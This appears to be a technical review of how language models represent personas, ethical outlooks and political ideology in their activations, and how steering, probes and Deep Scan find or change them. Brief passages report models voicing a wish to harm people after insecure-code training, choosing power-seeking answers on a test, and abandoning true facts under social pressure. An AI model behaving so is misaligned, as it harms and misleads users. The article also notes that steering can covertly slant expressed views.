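# Steering the traits and values that language models express: how it works, what it could do and what it risks

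## Personas, expressed beliefs and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model can write as a cheerful extravert or a gloomy recluse, argue for or against a tax cut, and reason like a utilitarian or a moral nihilist. Researchers can find traces of such traits and outlooks in the numbers that a model computes while it writes, and they can change the text by changing those numbers. This is called steering, and it leaves the model's stored parameters (its weights) and the words the user typed unchanged.

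### From a sentence to the next word

A language model given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays", an example from *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about four characters, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. If each of the three words here is one token, the model looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and so read and change what happens inside it.

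These lists then pass up through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in the largest. A layer adds to the list and passes it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no computing of its own; it is just the starting list plus everything that the layers have added so far, and every later layer can read it. Leaving out some technical steps, the stream r after layer ℓ is

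r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a and m are the contributions of the layer's two parts. The list of numbers at a given layer for a given token is an activation.

The term a comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key computed for each token so far, and copies information from each in proportion to how well its key matches the query. The term m comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In the Jordan example, one attention head copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward networks combine the two names into a representation of one man and add what the model learned about him in training, including his sport. Another head copies that to the position of "plays", where the model uses it. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers,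 or 1,024 in all. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) examined each of these heads individually.

After the last layer, the model compares the last token's final list, r(L), with a stored list u(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. The probability that v comes next is proportional to exp(u(v) · r(L)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model draws a token from these probabilities, most likely "basketball", appends it and starts again. It writes about taxes or abortion in the same way, so changing the residual stream at an earlier layer can change the political views in the text as well as its factual claims.

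Engineers call this design a decoder-only transformer, and it remains the dominant one. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists several variants in current use, including more efficient forms of attention and "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the experts still read from and write to one residual stream. Most steering experiments use fairly small open-weight models, but *Prompt Geometry* (2026) reports that even very small ones differ from frontier models in width, depth and training data rather than in structure. It is therefore reasonable to expect the methods to carry over to frontier models, though any particular finding may not.

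### Properties as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which researchers call activation space. Two dimensions are easier to picture and illustrate the idea nearly as well. If a model had only two numbers per token, a researcher could give it a few hundred political statements and plot each one as a dot on graph paper. The conservative statements might land mostly towards the upper right and the liberal ones towards the lower left. An arrow from the middle of the liberal dots to the middle of the conservative dots would then be a direction for political ideology, and how far a dot lies along the arrow would measure how conservative the statement is.

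Suppose the arrow is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A statement at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, on the conservative side, and one at (−1, −2) scores −2.2. A statement at (4, −3) scores exactly zero, although it lies farther from the centre than either of the others. It is unusual in some way unrelated to ideology, perhaps in its topic or formality. Neither coordinate alone measures politics, and the same holds in real models. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the parts that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour. This is why researchers mostly look for directions rather than single meaningful entries in the list.

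A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions, and one point can lie far along several of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, whose point might lie far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

The idea that properties correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known early evidence came from representing single words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction represented gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025, and found that people mean different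 things by it. The strong version, that models represent every property as a direction, is false, because language models represent some properties in other ways, such as the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that models represent some properties as directions, has many supporting cases, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places and the liberal–conservative divide. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case isn't one of those properties.

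The accuracy of a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations trained to predict a label, can depend heavily on how researchers define the property. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes told white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction means little unless it specifies the model, the place inside it, the property and the test data. Kim and colleagues use a practical standard of this sort, counting a property as linear if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible probes do no better.

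Even a very accurate probe shows only that information can be read from a model's activations, and the model's later layers may not use that information. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes to match. Steering is therefore a way to test how a model works as well as a way to control it.

### Personas

In this field, a persona is a set of traits, values and beliefs that a model can represent or write from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how models acquire personas. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a huge range of documents continue, and many of those documents have people in them. In one of the paper's example stories, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some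 representation of what each of them wants and knows. Developers then train the model further on dialogues, which on this account refines one of the many characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, a study of where in a model personas show up, chose fourteen personas from three families. The Big Five personality traits are openness (roughly, curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and low mood). Psychologists favour this scheme because people's scores stay fairly stable and help to predict what they will do in different situations. The ethical theories are:

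- utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce
- deontology, for which some acts are right or wrong in themselves
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- cultural relativism, which ties right and wrong to a society's own standards
- moral nihilism, which denies that anything is really right or wrong

The political family has liberal and conservative personas, in the American sense, and two narrower ones, one opposed to immigration and one opposed to LGBTQ rights.

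An arrow represents some of these families better than others. Extraversion has two ends, and so, at least by convention, does left–right ideology. Five ethical theories do not line up on any scale, and two of them can recommend the same act for different reasons. Even in politics, an arrow pointing away from liberalism may not point toward conservatism. Cintas and colleagues warn that a statement that does not fit their liberal persona need not fit the conservative one, because their labels record only whether a given outlook is present.

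### Representing, adopting and expressing a belief

A language model can represent the sentence "Immigration should fall sharply" as a conservative position, much as a political scientist of any party would. It can adopt the position, for example when someone asks it to write a speech in favour. Or it can express the position by default, when a user asks a plain question about immigration and mentions no point of view. A good deal of confusion about "biased" models comes from mixing these up.

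In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) give a clear example of a model representing political views without adopting them. They measured where 9,493 common words fell along a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. With no instruction about perspective, the model had both directions, but words' positions on them were unrelated (a correlation of .02). After the single instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", more liberal words also fell closer to "good" (.75). After the matching instruction for a conservative Republican, more conservative words did (.79).

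Something similar happens with truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to simple science questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a couple of worked examples, the false answers moved to the "factual" side. A direction for ethical answers flipped as well. The first direction might have tracked the expected answer rather than the true one, so they fitted a new direction that still separated true from false answers on opposite day. It also flipped during long role-play conversations, but only for questions on the conversation's topic. Answers about general science facts stayed roughly where they were.

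A model can contain a conservative direction without leaning conservative. Its leaning shows in what it writes when nobody has assigned it a view, and depends heavily on how the developer trained the Assistant. Earlier studies that Cintas and colleagues cite found a default lean towards liberal viewpoints.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that reliably gives an answer believes it, and the experimental evidence is mixed. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, they gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions, and used some of the responses to infer a single number, a "degree of belief". For the most capable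 models, that number predicted the remaining responses well, ranking them correctly about 80–95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. All the cases had a factual yes-or-no answer, and it is unknown how far the result extends to topics such as abortion or the ethics of lying.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that models would keep under pressure. They challenged sixteen models on propositions as basic as 2 + 2 = 4, using no counter-evidence, only appeals to friendship and general scepticism. Models gave way in some conversations, and some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends trust each other. Newer models held out longer. The study does not measure how common such conversations are, but a person who yielded on these points would not seem to have held them very firmly.

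Any beliefs would also need a holder, and Beckmann and Butlin weigh several candidates, including the model running in a single conversation and the model in a particular persona. Marks and colleagues think it is fraught to attribute beliefs to the underlying model but sensible to attribute them to the characters it writes, as readers do with characters in a novel.

Using the term "expressed belief" doesn't require settling any of this. It means a position that appears in a model's output, whether or not anything holds it. Steering experiments measure output, so their data can support claims about expressed beliefs but little more. The term is also enough for most practical purposes, since a slanted answer is just as persuasive whether or not anything in the machine believed it.

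### Prompting, retraining and steering

The three main ways to change what a model expresses are prompting, retraining and steering. Prompting means giving the model a written instruction, such as "Suppose you are a person who is highly agreeable". It takes little effort and is by far the most common method, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) notes that prompts often can't completely override a model's trained habits. Retraining changes the weights with new examples. Its effects go deeper, but it is impractical for an application that has to switch personas from one moment to the next, and it can change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Marks and colleagues describe models that expressed a wish to harm people after developers trained them to write insecure code. Steering changes the activations while the model generates text and leaves the weights alone, so an operator can turn it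 up, down or off between answers. Retraining and steering can overlap, because some light forms of retraining can amount to adding one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream at every token. Beckmann and Butlin observe that if this list points along a persona's direction, the two are the same operation. Anyone who can write to a model can prompt it, and anyone who can see the whole conversation can read the prompt. Steering requires access to the running model, which the company hosting it has but a chat user does not, and it isn't visible in either the prompt or the weights.

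## Where personas are encoded in a model

If a model represents conservatism or extraversion in its activations, researchers should be able to find out where. For conservatism, they would look for the layers that separate conservative statements from others, and for which of the thousands of numbers in an activation differ between them. Cintas and colleagues tried to find both for fourteen personas. They concluded that personas separate clearly only in the last third of a model's layers, that ethical outlooks overlap heavily, and that political outlooks overlap less. Their evidence for the overlap among ethical outlooks is fairly good. Their claim about layers depends a lot on the choice of measure, and some of their own results conflict with their claim about politics.

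### The statements

The study uses statements from a collection that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. They had a language model write statements that a person with a given outlook would agree with and other people would not. A model also labelled each statement as matching the persona or not, with a confidence score. For example, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" matches extraversion, and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" does not. Cintas and colleagues kept statements labelled with a confidence of at least 0.85 and used 300 matching and 300 non-matching ones per persona, or 8,400 in all. The statements are in English, and the political ones are mostly about American politics.

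The non-matching statements do not all differ from the matching ones in the same way. One for utilitarianism recommends maximising average rather than total well-being, which many philosophers would still call utilitarian. The non-matching example for agreeableness is about rudely insisting on one's own way, so a model could separate it from the matching ones by how pleasant the language is. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) warns that a contrast between two sets of examples can pick up patterns of wording along with the trait. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), which used the same collection, points out that each statement is labelled for only one persona. There is therefore no way to check whether a statement fits several.

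Model-written test material can have worse faults. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* examined a dataset on risky AI tendencies from the same 2022 project. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, although both sets were supposed to measure the same thing. Nobody has shown that the persona statements are this unreliable, but a high confidence score from a model is weak evidence that they are reliable.

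### Comparing layers

Cintas and colleagues ran the statements through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and IBM's Granite-7B-Instruct. Each model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and each token's activation at a layer consists of 4,096 numbers. At every layer the researchers kept only the activation for a statement's last token, where attention can gather information from the whole statement.

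For each persona, they took 100 matching and 100 non-matching activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, so a few numbers can represent each activation instead of 4,096. They then used four scores to measure how far apart the two groups were.

The silhouette score is the easiest to interpret. For one statement, let a be its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

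s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the persona is the average over all its statements. It can run from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. For agreeableness in Llama 3, it rose from 0.50 at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 31. Roughly speaking, a typical statement was twice as far from the other group as from its own at layer 1, and nearly five times as far at layer 31. The score rose for all fourteen personas, to between 0.77 and 0.82.

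The distance between the centres of the two groups rose far more, from 0.40 to 27.6 for agreeableness. Cintas and colleagues plot this distance across the layers of all three models, and it is largest from about layer 20 onwards. Taken alone, it is poor evidence that the groups are easier to tell apart in those layers, because activations tend to grow as each layer adds to the residual stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which would nearly quadruple the length of activations over 30 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude from input to output as common. If every activation became fifty times longer, the two groups would be fifty times farther apart but no easier to tell apart. The silhouette score would not change, because a and b would both be fifty times larger.

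Mistral's results look a lot like this. From layer 1 to layer 31, the distance between groups increased for all fourteen personas (from 0.11 to 5.40 for agreeableness), but the silhouette score fell for all fourteen (from 0.37 to 0.25 for agreeableness and from 0.53 to 0.18 for moral nihilism). By that score, Mistral separates personas better at layer 1 than at layer 31. Cintas and colleagues acknowledge that some measures favour earlier layers for some personas, but this understates a reversal that held for every persona in one of the three models.

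At Granite's last layer, the group centres are 16 to 19 apart for nine personas and between about 2,000 and 28,000 apart for the other five. A few extremely large numbers in the activations probably explain the larger distances, since it is hard to believe that Granite separates virtue ethics from its opposite over a thousand times more sharply than it does deontology.

Researchers using other measures have found the strongest signals at other depths. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) trained linear probes on the same Llama 3 model to tell which of the Big Five traits a questionnaire item describes. The probes became accurate about a fifth of the way through the model and remained so to the end. On a two-dimensional map, however, the five groups of items tended to become less distinct in later layers, as measured by the silhouette score. Harada and Hamada suggest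 that models recognise traits early but rely on later layers to write in character. That doesn't explain the disagreement with Cintas and colleagues, whose models also only read statements. The disagreement seems more likely to come from the tasks, since Harada and Hamada sorted items into five traits, while Cintas and colleagues told the two ends of one trait apart. Harada and Hamada also had only 60 items, and their prompt listed the five possible labels.

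Middle layers represent personas well when models write the text themselves. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, had three models answer 40 questions as each of about 2,000 personas, and recorded activations at the end of the answers. The distances between personas that best predicted which ones behaved alike were at layer 16 in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and layer 14 in Mistral, although the study considered only layers 12 to 20. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared how 385 traits relate to one another in human judgments and inside Qwen 2.5-7B, and found the closest match at layer 20 of 28.

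Depth seems to matter for personas in particular. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares how persona representations change between layers with how activations for general text change, a check that Cintas and colleagues did not make. The two changed most sharply at different layers, so the persona pattern was not just a by-product of general processing. Still, personas are not located in any single layer, and finding the best layer to steer requires experiments on a model's output.

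### How Deep Scan works

Cintas and colleagues next studied the last layer of Llama 3, where their scores were highest. They used a method called Deep Scan to find which of the 4,096 positions in the activation have unusual values when a statement matches a persona. Some of the team had earlier used the method to detect computer-generated images and false statements.

Deep Scan first establishes a baseline. To study the conservative persona, a researcher runs statements that don't match it through the model and records the values at each position. The values recorded at a position form its expected distribution.

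The researcher then runs a mixture of matching and non-matching statements and gives every number in their activations an empirical p-value, which measures how unusual it is. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, give the formula

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B),

where B is the number of reference statements and k is how many of them have a value at least as high at that position. Suppose there are 99 reference statements and a new statement has the value 2.1 at position 1,000. If three reference statements have 2.1 or more there, p is (1 + 3) / (1 + 99) = 0.04. The added ones ensure that a value higher than all the reference values still gets a p-value above zero, as *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) explains.

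One small p-value means little, because 4,096 positions will produce many by chance. Deep Scan therefore scores whole blocks, each a set of statements combined with a set of positions. If the statements in a block were no different from the reference statements, about 5% of its p-values would be below 0.05. The score measures how far the actual number exceeds the expected one. Rateike and colleagues used a statistic called Higher Criticism,

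F = (n − tN) / √(N t (1 − t)),

for a block with N p-values, n of which are below a threshold t. (Their version ignores the sign of the numerator.) Ten statements and 40 positions make 400 p-values, of which about 20 should be below 0.05 by chance. If 58 are, the score is (58 − 20) / √19, or about 8.7. They tried ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 and kept the highest score.

The last step is to search for the block with the highest score. There are 2^4096 possible sets of positions alone, which is too many to check. Deep Scan holds the positions fixed and finds the best set of statements, then holds those statements fixed and finds the best set of positions, and repeats until the score stops rising. *Towards creativity characterization of generative models via group-based subset scanning* (2021) describes a mathematical shortcut that makes each of these steps fast. For a given threshold, if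 the statements are ranked by their share of small p-values, the best set is always the top one, the top two, the top three or so on down the list. With 200 statements, there are only 200 sets to try. The search can still get stuck on a block that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The positions in the winning block are the persona's "salient" positions. A researcher can check the scan by looking up the labels of the statements in the block. Precision is the share of statements in the block that match the persona, and recall is the share of all matching statements that are in the block.

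Deep Scan did well at separating statements that match a persona from non-matching statements for the same persona. Its precision ranged from 0.77 for deontology to nearly 1 for openness, and its recall from 0.76 to nearly 1. About half of the test statements seem to have been matching ones, because two comparison methods that selected nearly everything had a precision of about 0.5. At layer 1, by contrast, Deep Scan's precision for the three traits tested was only 0.39 to 0.60, and it found at most a quarter of the matching statements. These results are better evidence for late layers than the distances are, but they don't show what happens between layers 1 and 31.

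There are also two reasons to doubt the silhouette scores. Conscientiousness already had a score of 0.64 at layer 1, which should mean two well-separated groups, yet Deep Scan could not find them. And most of Llama 3's scores barely changed, even in the third decimal place, across five runs that supposedly used different random samples. Scores from fresh samples of 100 statements should vary more, so the runs may have reused the same samples.

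### Which positions personas share

Cintas and colleagues compared the salient positions of personas in the same family:

| Family | Personas | Positions shared by all | Positions unique to each persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 5 | 719 (17.6%) | 15–57 (0.4–1.4%) |
| Political | 4 | 386 (9.4%) | 84–227 (2.1–5.5%) |
| Personality | 5 | 312 (7.6%) | 62–209 (1.5–5.1%) |

They infer that the ethical personas have much in common inside the model and that the political ones are the most distinct.

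Some of this would happen by chance. If each persona's salient set were a random half of the 4,096 positions, each persona would have about 6.3% of the positions to itself in a family of four, but only 3.1% in a family of five. The political family has four members, which could by itself explain its small lead over personality. Family size can't explain the large overlap among ethical personas, because five random sets would share fewer positions than four. That finding probably holds, unless the ethical sets are bigger.

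The sizes of the sets are uncertain. The study lists 1,167 salient positions for agreeableness in one table and 2,210 in another, with the same precision and recall, and there are similar discrepancies for conscientiousness and openness. The sets for the five personality traits share 312 positions. Random sets of the larger sizes would share about 185, and random sets of the smaller sizes would share fewer than ten. The larger sizes would also mean that a single trait involves 42% to 66% of the activation, which would be hard to call "localized".

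Harada and Hamada found that different Big Five traits shared far fewer units in Llama 3's feed-forward networks than random selection would produce. But they had picked units that could distinguish one trait from the other four, so the low overlap is less surprising.

Cintas and colleagues also tested whether the scan could distinguish each of the fourteen personas from the others in its family, which is harder. It worked well for four of them (opposition to immigration, opposition to LGBTQ rights, neuroticism and moral nihilism), with precision from 0.74 to 0.97 and recall from 0.79 to 0.98. For nine others, precision was only 0.42 to 0.63. For utilitarianism, precision was high (0.93), but the scan found only half of the persona's statements.

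Both of the broad political personas were among the nine. Of the political statements the scan selected as conservative, 47% were conservative, and 57% of those it selected as liberal were liberal. How good these results are depends on the mix of test statements, which the study does not report for this test. If half of the statements were conservative, 47% is no better than picking at random. When Rateike and colleagues used Deep Scan to look for false statements, 45% precision was a respectable result because only 10% of the test set was false.

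Overlap between the personas' statements could explain the conservative result. Two of the other three political personas oppose immigration and LGBTQ rights, and many of their statements are things a conservative might say. For example, "I want to preserve traditional values" belongs to the anti-LGBTQ set, while a statement about believing in family values and traditions belongs to the conservative one. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the liberal result, because all three alternatives lean right and liberal statements should stand out. That result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that political views have distinct locations, at least for liberalism and conservatism in general, though the claim fits the two single-issue personas better. The ethical results also fit poorly with the study's abstract, which gives moral nihilism and utilitarianism as its example of overlapping outlooks.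 These two had the highest precision of the five ethical personas in this test.

Telling the three families apart was much easier, with precision between 0.89 and nearly 1. The positions that identified ethics did not overlap with those that identified personality, while ethics and politics shared about 7% and politics and personality about 12%. But statements about immigration, right and wrong, and enjoying parties differ in both topic and wording, and a model would need to represent those topics even if it had no representation of personas.

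### Positions are not directions

Deep Scan examines the activation one position at a time, whereas most steering methods use a direction, which can involve every position. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that the value at a single position tends to carry over smoothly from layer to layer, so individual positions have some meaning. But comparing two personas by the positions they share can be misleading about how they relate.

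In a model with only two numbers per token, one persona might shift activations along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so shifting activations along one doesn't change their component along the other. But both shifts raise the first number, so someone scanning for high values would conclude that the two personas are encoded in the same place.

Conversely, the scan can report two separate locations for opposite personas that lie along a single line. If conservative statements shift activations along (0.6, −0.8) and liberal ones along (−0.6, 0.8), the conservative statements raise the first number and the liberal ones raise the second. Because activations can be unusually high or unusually low, Rateike and colleagues combined scans for both. Cintas and colleagues' p-value, as they describe it, counts only unusually high values. Some of the apparent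 separation between political personas might therefore come from a single left–right direction, which a linear probe would be better able to find.

Finally, Cintas and colleagues only gave the models statements to read and did not ask them to adopt a persona or express a view. The models might use different activation positions when arguing for a conservative policy. The researchers suggest that the salient positions could allow more precise control over what models express, and they ask who would decide which personas are desirable. But they did not change any activations, so their study does not show whether altering those positions would have any useful effect, such as making Llama 3 write more like a conservative.

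## Political ideology as a direction in activation space

Deep Scan has trouble with conservative statements, but researchers using linear probes have found a left–right direction in the activation space of several families of models. This direction predicts how members of the US Congress vote and, from a tweet, the party of the politician who wrote it. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to ideology and how much to party membership and whatever else goes with it.

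### Training a probe

A linear probe's prediction ŷ for an activation x is the weighted sum ŷ = θ · x. Kim and colleagues chose the weights θ by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where yᵢ is the true score of politician i. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which helps to stop the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. That is a real danger here, because a head in Llama-2-7b-chat produces 128 numbers and each probe learned from only 276 politicians. In the event, the penalty made little difference. Llama 2's best probe scored 0.85 with it and 0.82 without it, on the scale described below.

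The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the predicted score rises fastest. Researchers can therefore use them to measure ideology or add them to an activation as a steering vector.

The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. A statistical model places lawmakers who usually vote together close to each other and those who rarely agree far apart. It finds the positions that best reproduce the voting record, so nobody has to decide which bills are conservative. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The probing studies ignore a second dimension, which captures divisions that have mattered at particular times, such as regional and racial ones. The method lets a lawmaker's position change only at a steady rate over time, which makes scores from different Congresses comparable.

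DW-NOMINATE is a standard measure, but it describes how a small elite votes. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, notes that it correlates very strongly with party and may miss populism and the more complicated beliefs of ordinary people.

### Predicting how lawmakers vote

Kim and colleagues used the members of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including replacements and non-voting delegates, plus the president, for a total of 552 people. They asked the model to generate a statement by each politician and began its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at this point, before the model had written any of the statement. The name was therefore almost the only political information in the prompt.

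They trained a separate probe for each attention head on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They scored each probe by the Spearman rank correlation between its ranking of the politicians and DW-NOMINATE's, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The best head scored 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, and averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these scores to between 0.86 and 0.89. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 scored around 0.8. Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from another family, also had its most predictive heads in the middle layers.

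With more than a thousand heads to choose from, a probe on one of them might score well by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore shuffled the scores among the politicians and trained the probes again. The correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly the best score expected by chance from a thousand uninformative heads. They also tried an artificial label, sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between the liberal and conservative ends. Probes reached only about 0.55 on it, so the heads do not contain enough information to predict just any label. The representation is linear in the sense that small neural networks, which can learn curved relationships, did only about as well as linear probes, with correlations of 0.855 in Llama 2, 0.838 in Mistral and 0.872 in Vicuna.

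Most of the 0.85 correlation could come from party, however, so it is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the two parties are the same size and every Republican is to the right of every Democrat, which is close to the truth for this Congress. A probe that detected each politician's party and ordered members of the same party at random would still reach a correlation of 0.75. An overall correlation of 0.85 would require a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes probably do detect some of the difference between moderates and hardliners.

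Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested how much a politician's name alone contributes, using a control task unrelated to politics in which the models reversed the name's letters. The best heads still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, with correlations of 0.77 in Llama 2, 0.68 in Llama 3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.85, 0.88 and 0.83 when the prompt asked for a political statement. The correlations for the control task are close to what party alone would give. These models seem to retrieve a well-known politician's affiliation whether or not the task needs it, and a political prompt seems to add some further information.

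Models may also have seen DW-NOMINATE scores in training. If the probes only recovered memorised scores, they should fail on anything without one. Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without further training, to 400 American news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores. Each prompt ended with the outlet's name and "reported that". The probes' predictions correlated with ratings from Ad Fontes Media at 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. At Ad Fontes, at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right, rate each article.

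This is the study's best evidence that the direction is fairly general, since it carries over from people to organisations and from votes to journalism. The evidence still depends on reputation, because plenty of online text calls Fox News conservative, and a model could place an outlet correctly without representing anything about its arguments. Kim and colleagues did find that the probes gave sensible-looking readings on political essays, but they checked this only by inspecting examples.

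### Predicting party from tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on text instead of names, reasoning that a voting score doesn't measure how partisans talk. The data were 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer. The probes used logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of these activations into the probability that a Republican wrote the tweet.

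Tam reports the results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and between 0.67 and 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then rose slowly to about 0.945. From layer 14 on, probes that Tam trained on different parts of the data also pointed in nearly the same direction. Together with the results for lawmakers, this suggests that political information becomes easy to read around the middle of a model and stays easy to read in later layers, rather than appearing only in the last third, where Cintas and colleagues thought personas separate.

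Tam settled on layer 18, where the probe's AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out of training. Two other methods did much worse:

- When Tam showed the model a tweet and asked it for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.
- The difference of means, which is the arrow from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, had an AUC of 0.715.

The 64.4% is an accuracy and can't be compared directly with an AUC. Many tweets are not partisan, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". If a third of tweets are like this and the rest are obvious, the best possible accuracy is about 83%, because half of the guesses about the uninformative tweets will be wrong. The AUC would be 0.94, since a comparison is a random guess only when both tweets are uninformative, which happens one time in nine. The spread of scores that Tam reports also implies an accuracy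 of about 83% for the probe. A fair comparison is therefore about 83% against 64%.

Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than it reports. This may be right, but the probe had a big advantage because it learned from a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model had no examples. The probe could learn that one party's press offices favour a certain format, which wouldn't indicate party to a model without labelled examples. It may also have learned to recognise individual politicians. Tam used five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each member's tweets in a single fold. Without that precaution, a probe can do well on new tweets by recognising who wrote them. Showing the model some labelled tweets before asking it would better test what it can report.

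The gap between the probe and the difference of means has a different explanation. Tam takes it as a sign that partisanship in the model has several dimensions. It need not be. Imagine activations of two numbers, with Republican tweets centred on (1, 1) and Democratic ones on (−1, −1). The first number also varies a great deal for unrelated reasons, such as the length of the tweet, with a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means weights both numbers equally, so it picks up all of the irrelevant variation, and its AUC is only 0.61. A probe learns to rely on the second number and reaches 0.92. Both methods use a single direction, and the probe's is better because it avoids the noise. For two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best direction is

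Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D),

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how the activations vary within each party. This equals the difference of means only in special cases.

The distinction matters because researchers steer with both kinds of direction, and a direction that predicts ideology well isn't necessarily good for changing it. Kim and colleagues steered with their probes' weights. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains probes on every head of Llama 3.1 8B, uses them only to choose heads, and then steers along a difference of means.

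### What makes up the partisan direction

A probe does not explain which properties of a tweet raise or lower its score. To find out, Tam trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small subset of 32,768 learned directions, called features. In the first version, more than 27,000 features were active for a typical activation, too many to serve as an explanation, so Tam switched to a design that allows only 64 per activation.

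A probe given only these 64 active features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, against 0.935 for the full activation, so the features capture most of the partisan signal there. The gap had closed by the last layer. Of the ten features with the most weight at layer 18, five have recognisable political content. The thirty tweets that most strongly activate feature 9036 are all Republican attacks on the administration over subjects like the tax service, immigration enforcement and energy. The top thirty for feature 19268 are all Democratic. Others are harder to interpret. Feature 7612 responds to combative language from either party, and its top thirty tweets split 16 to 14 between the two.

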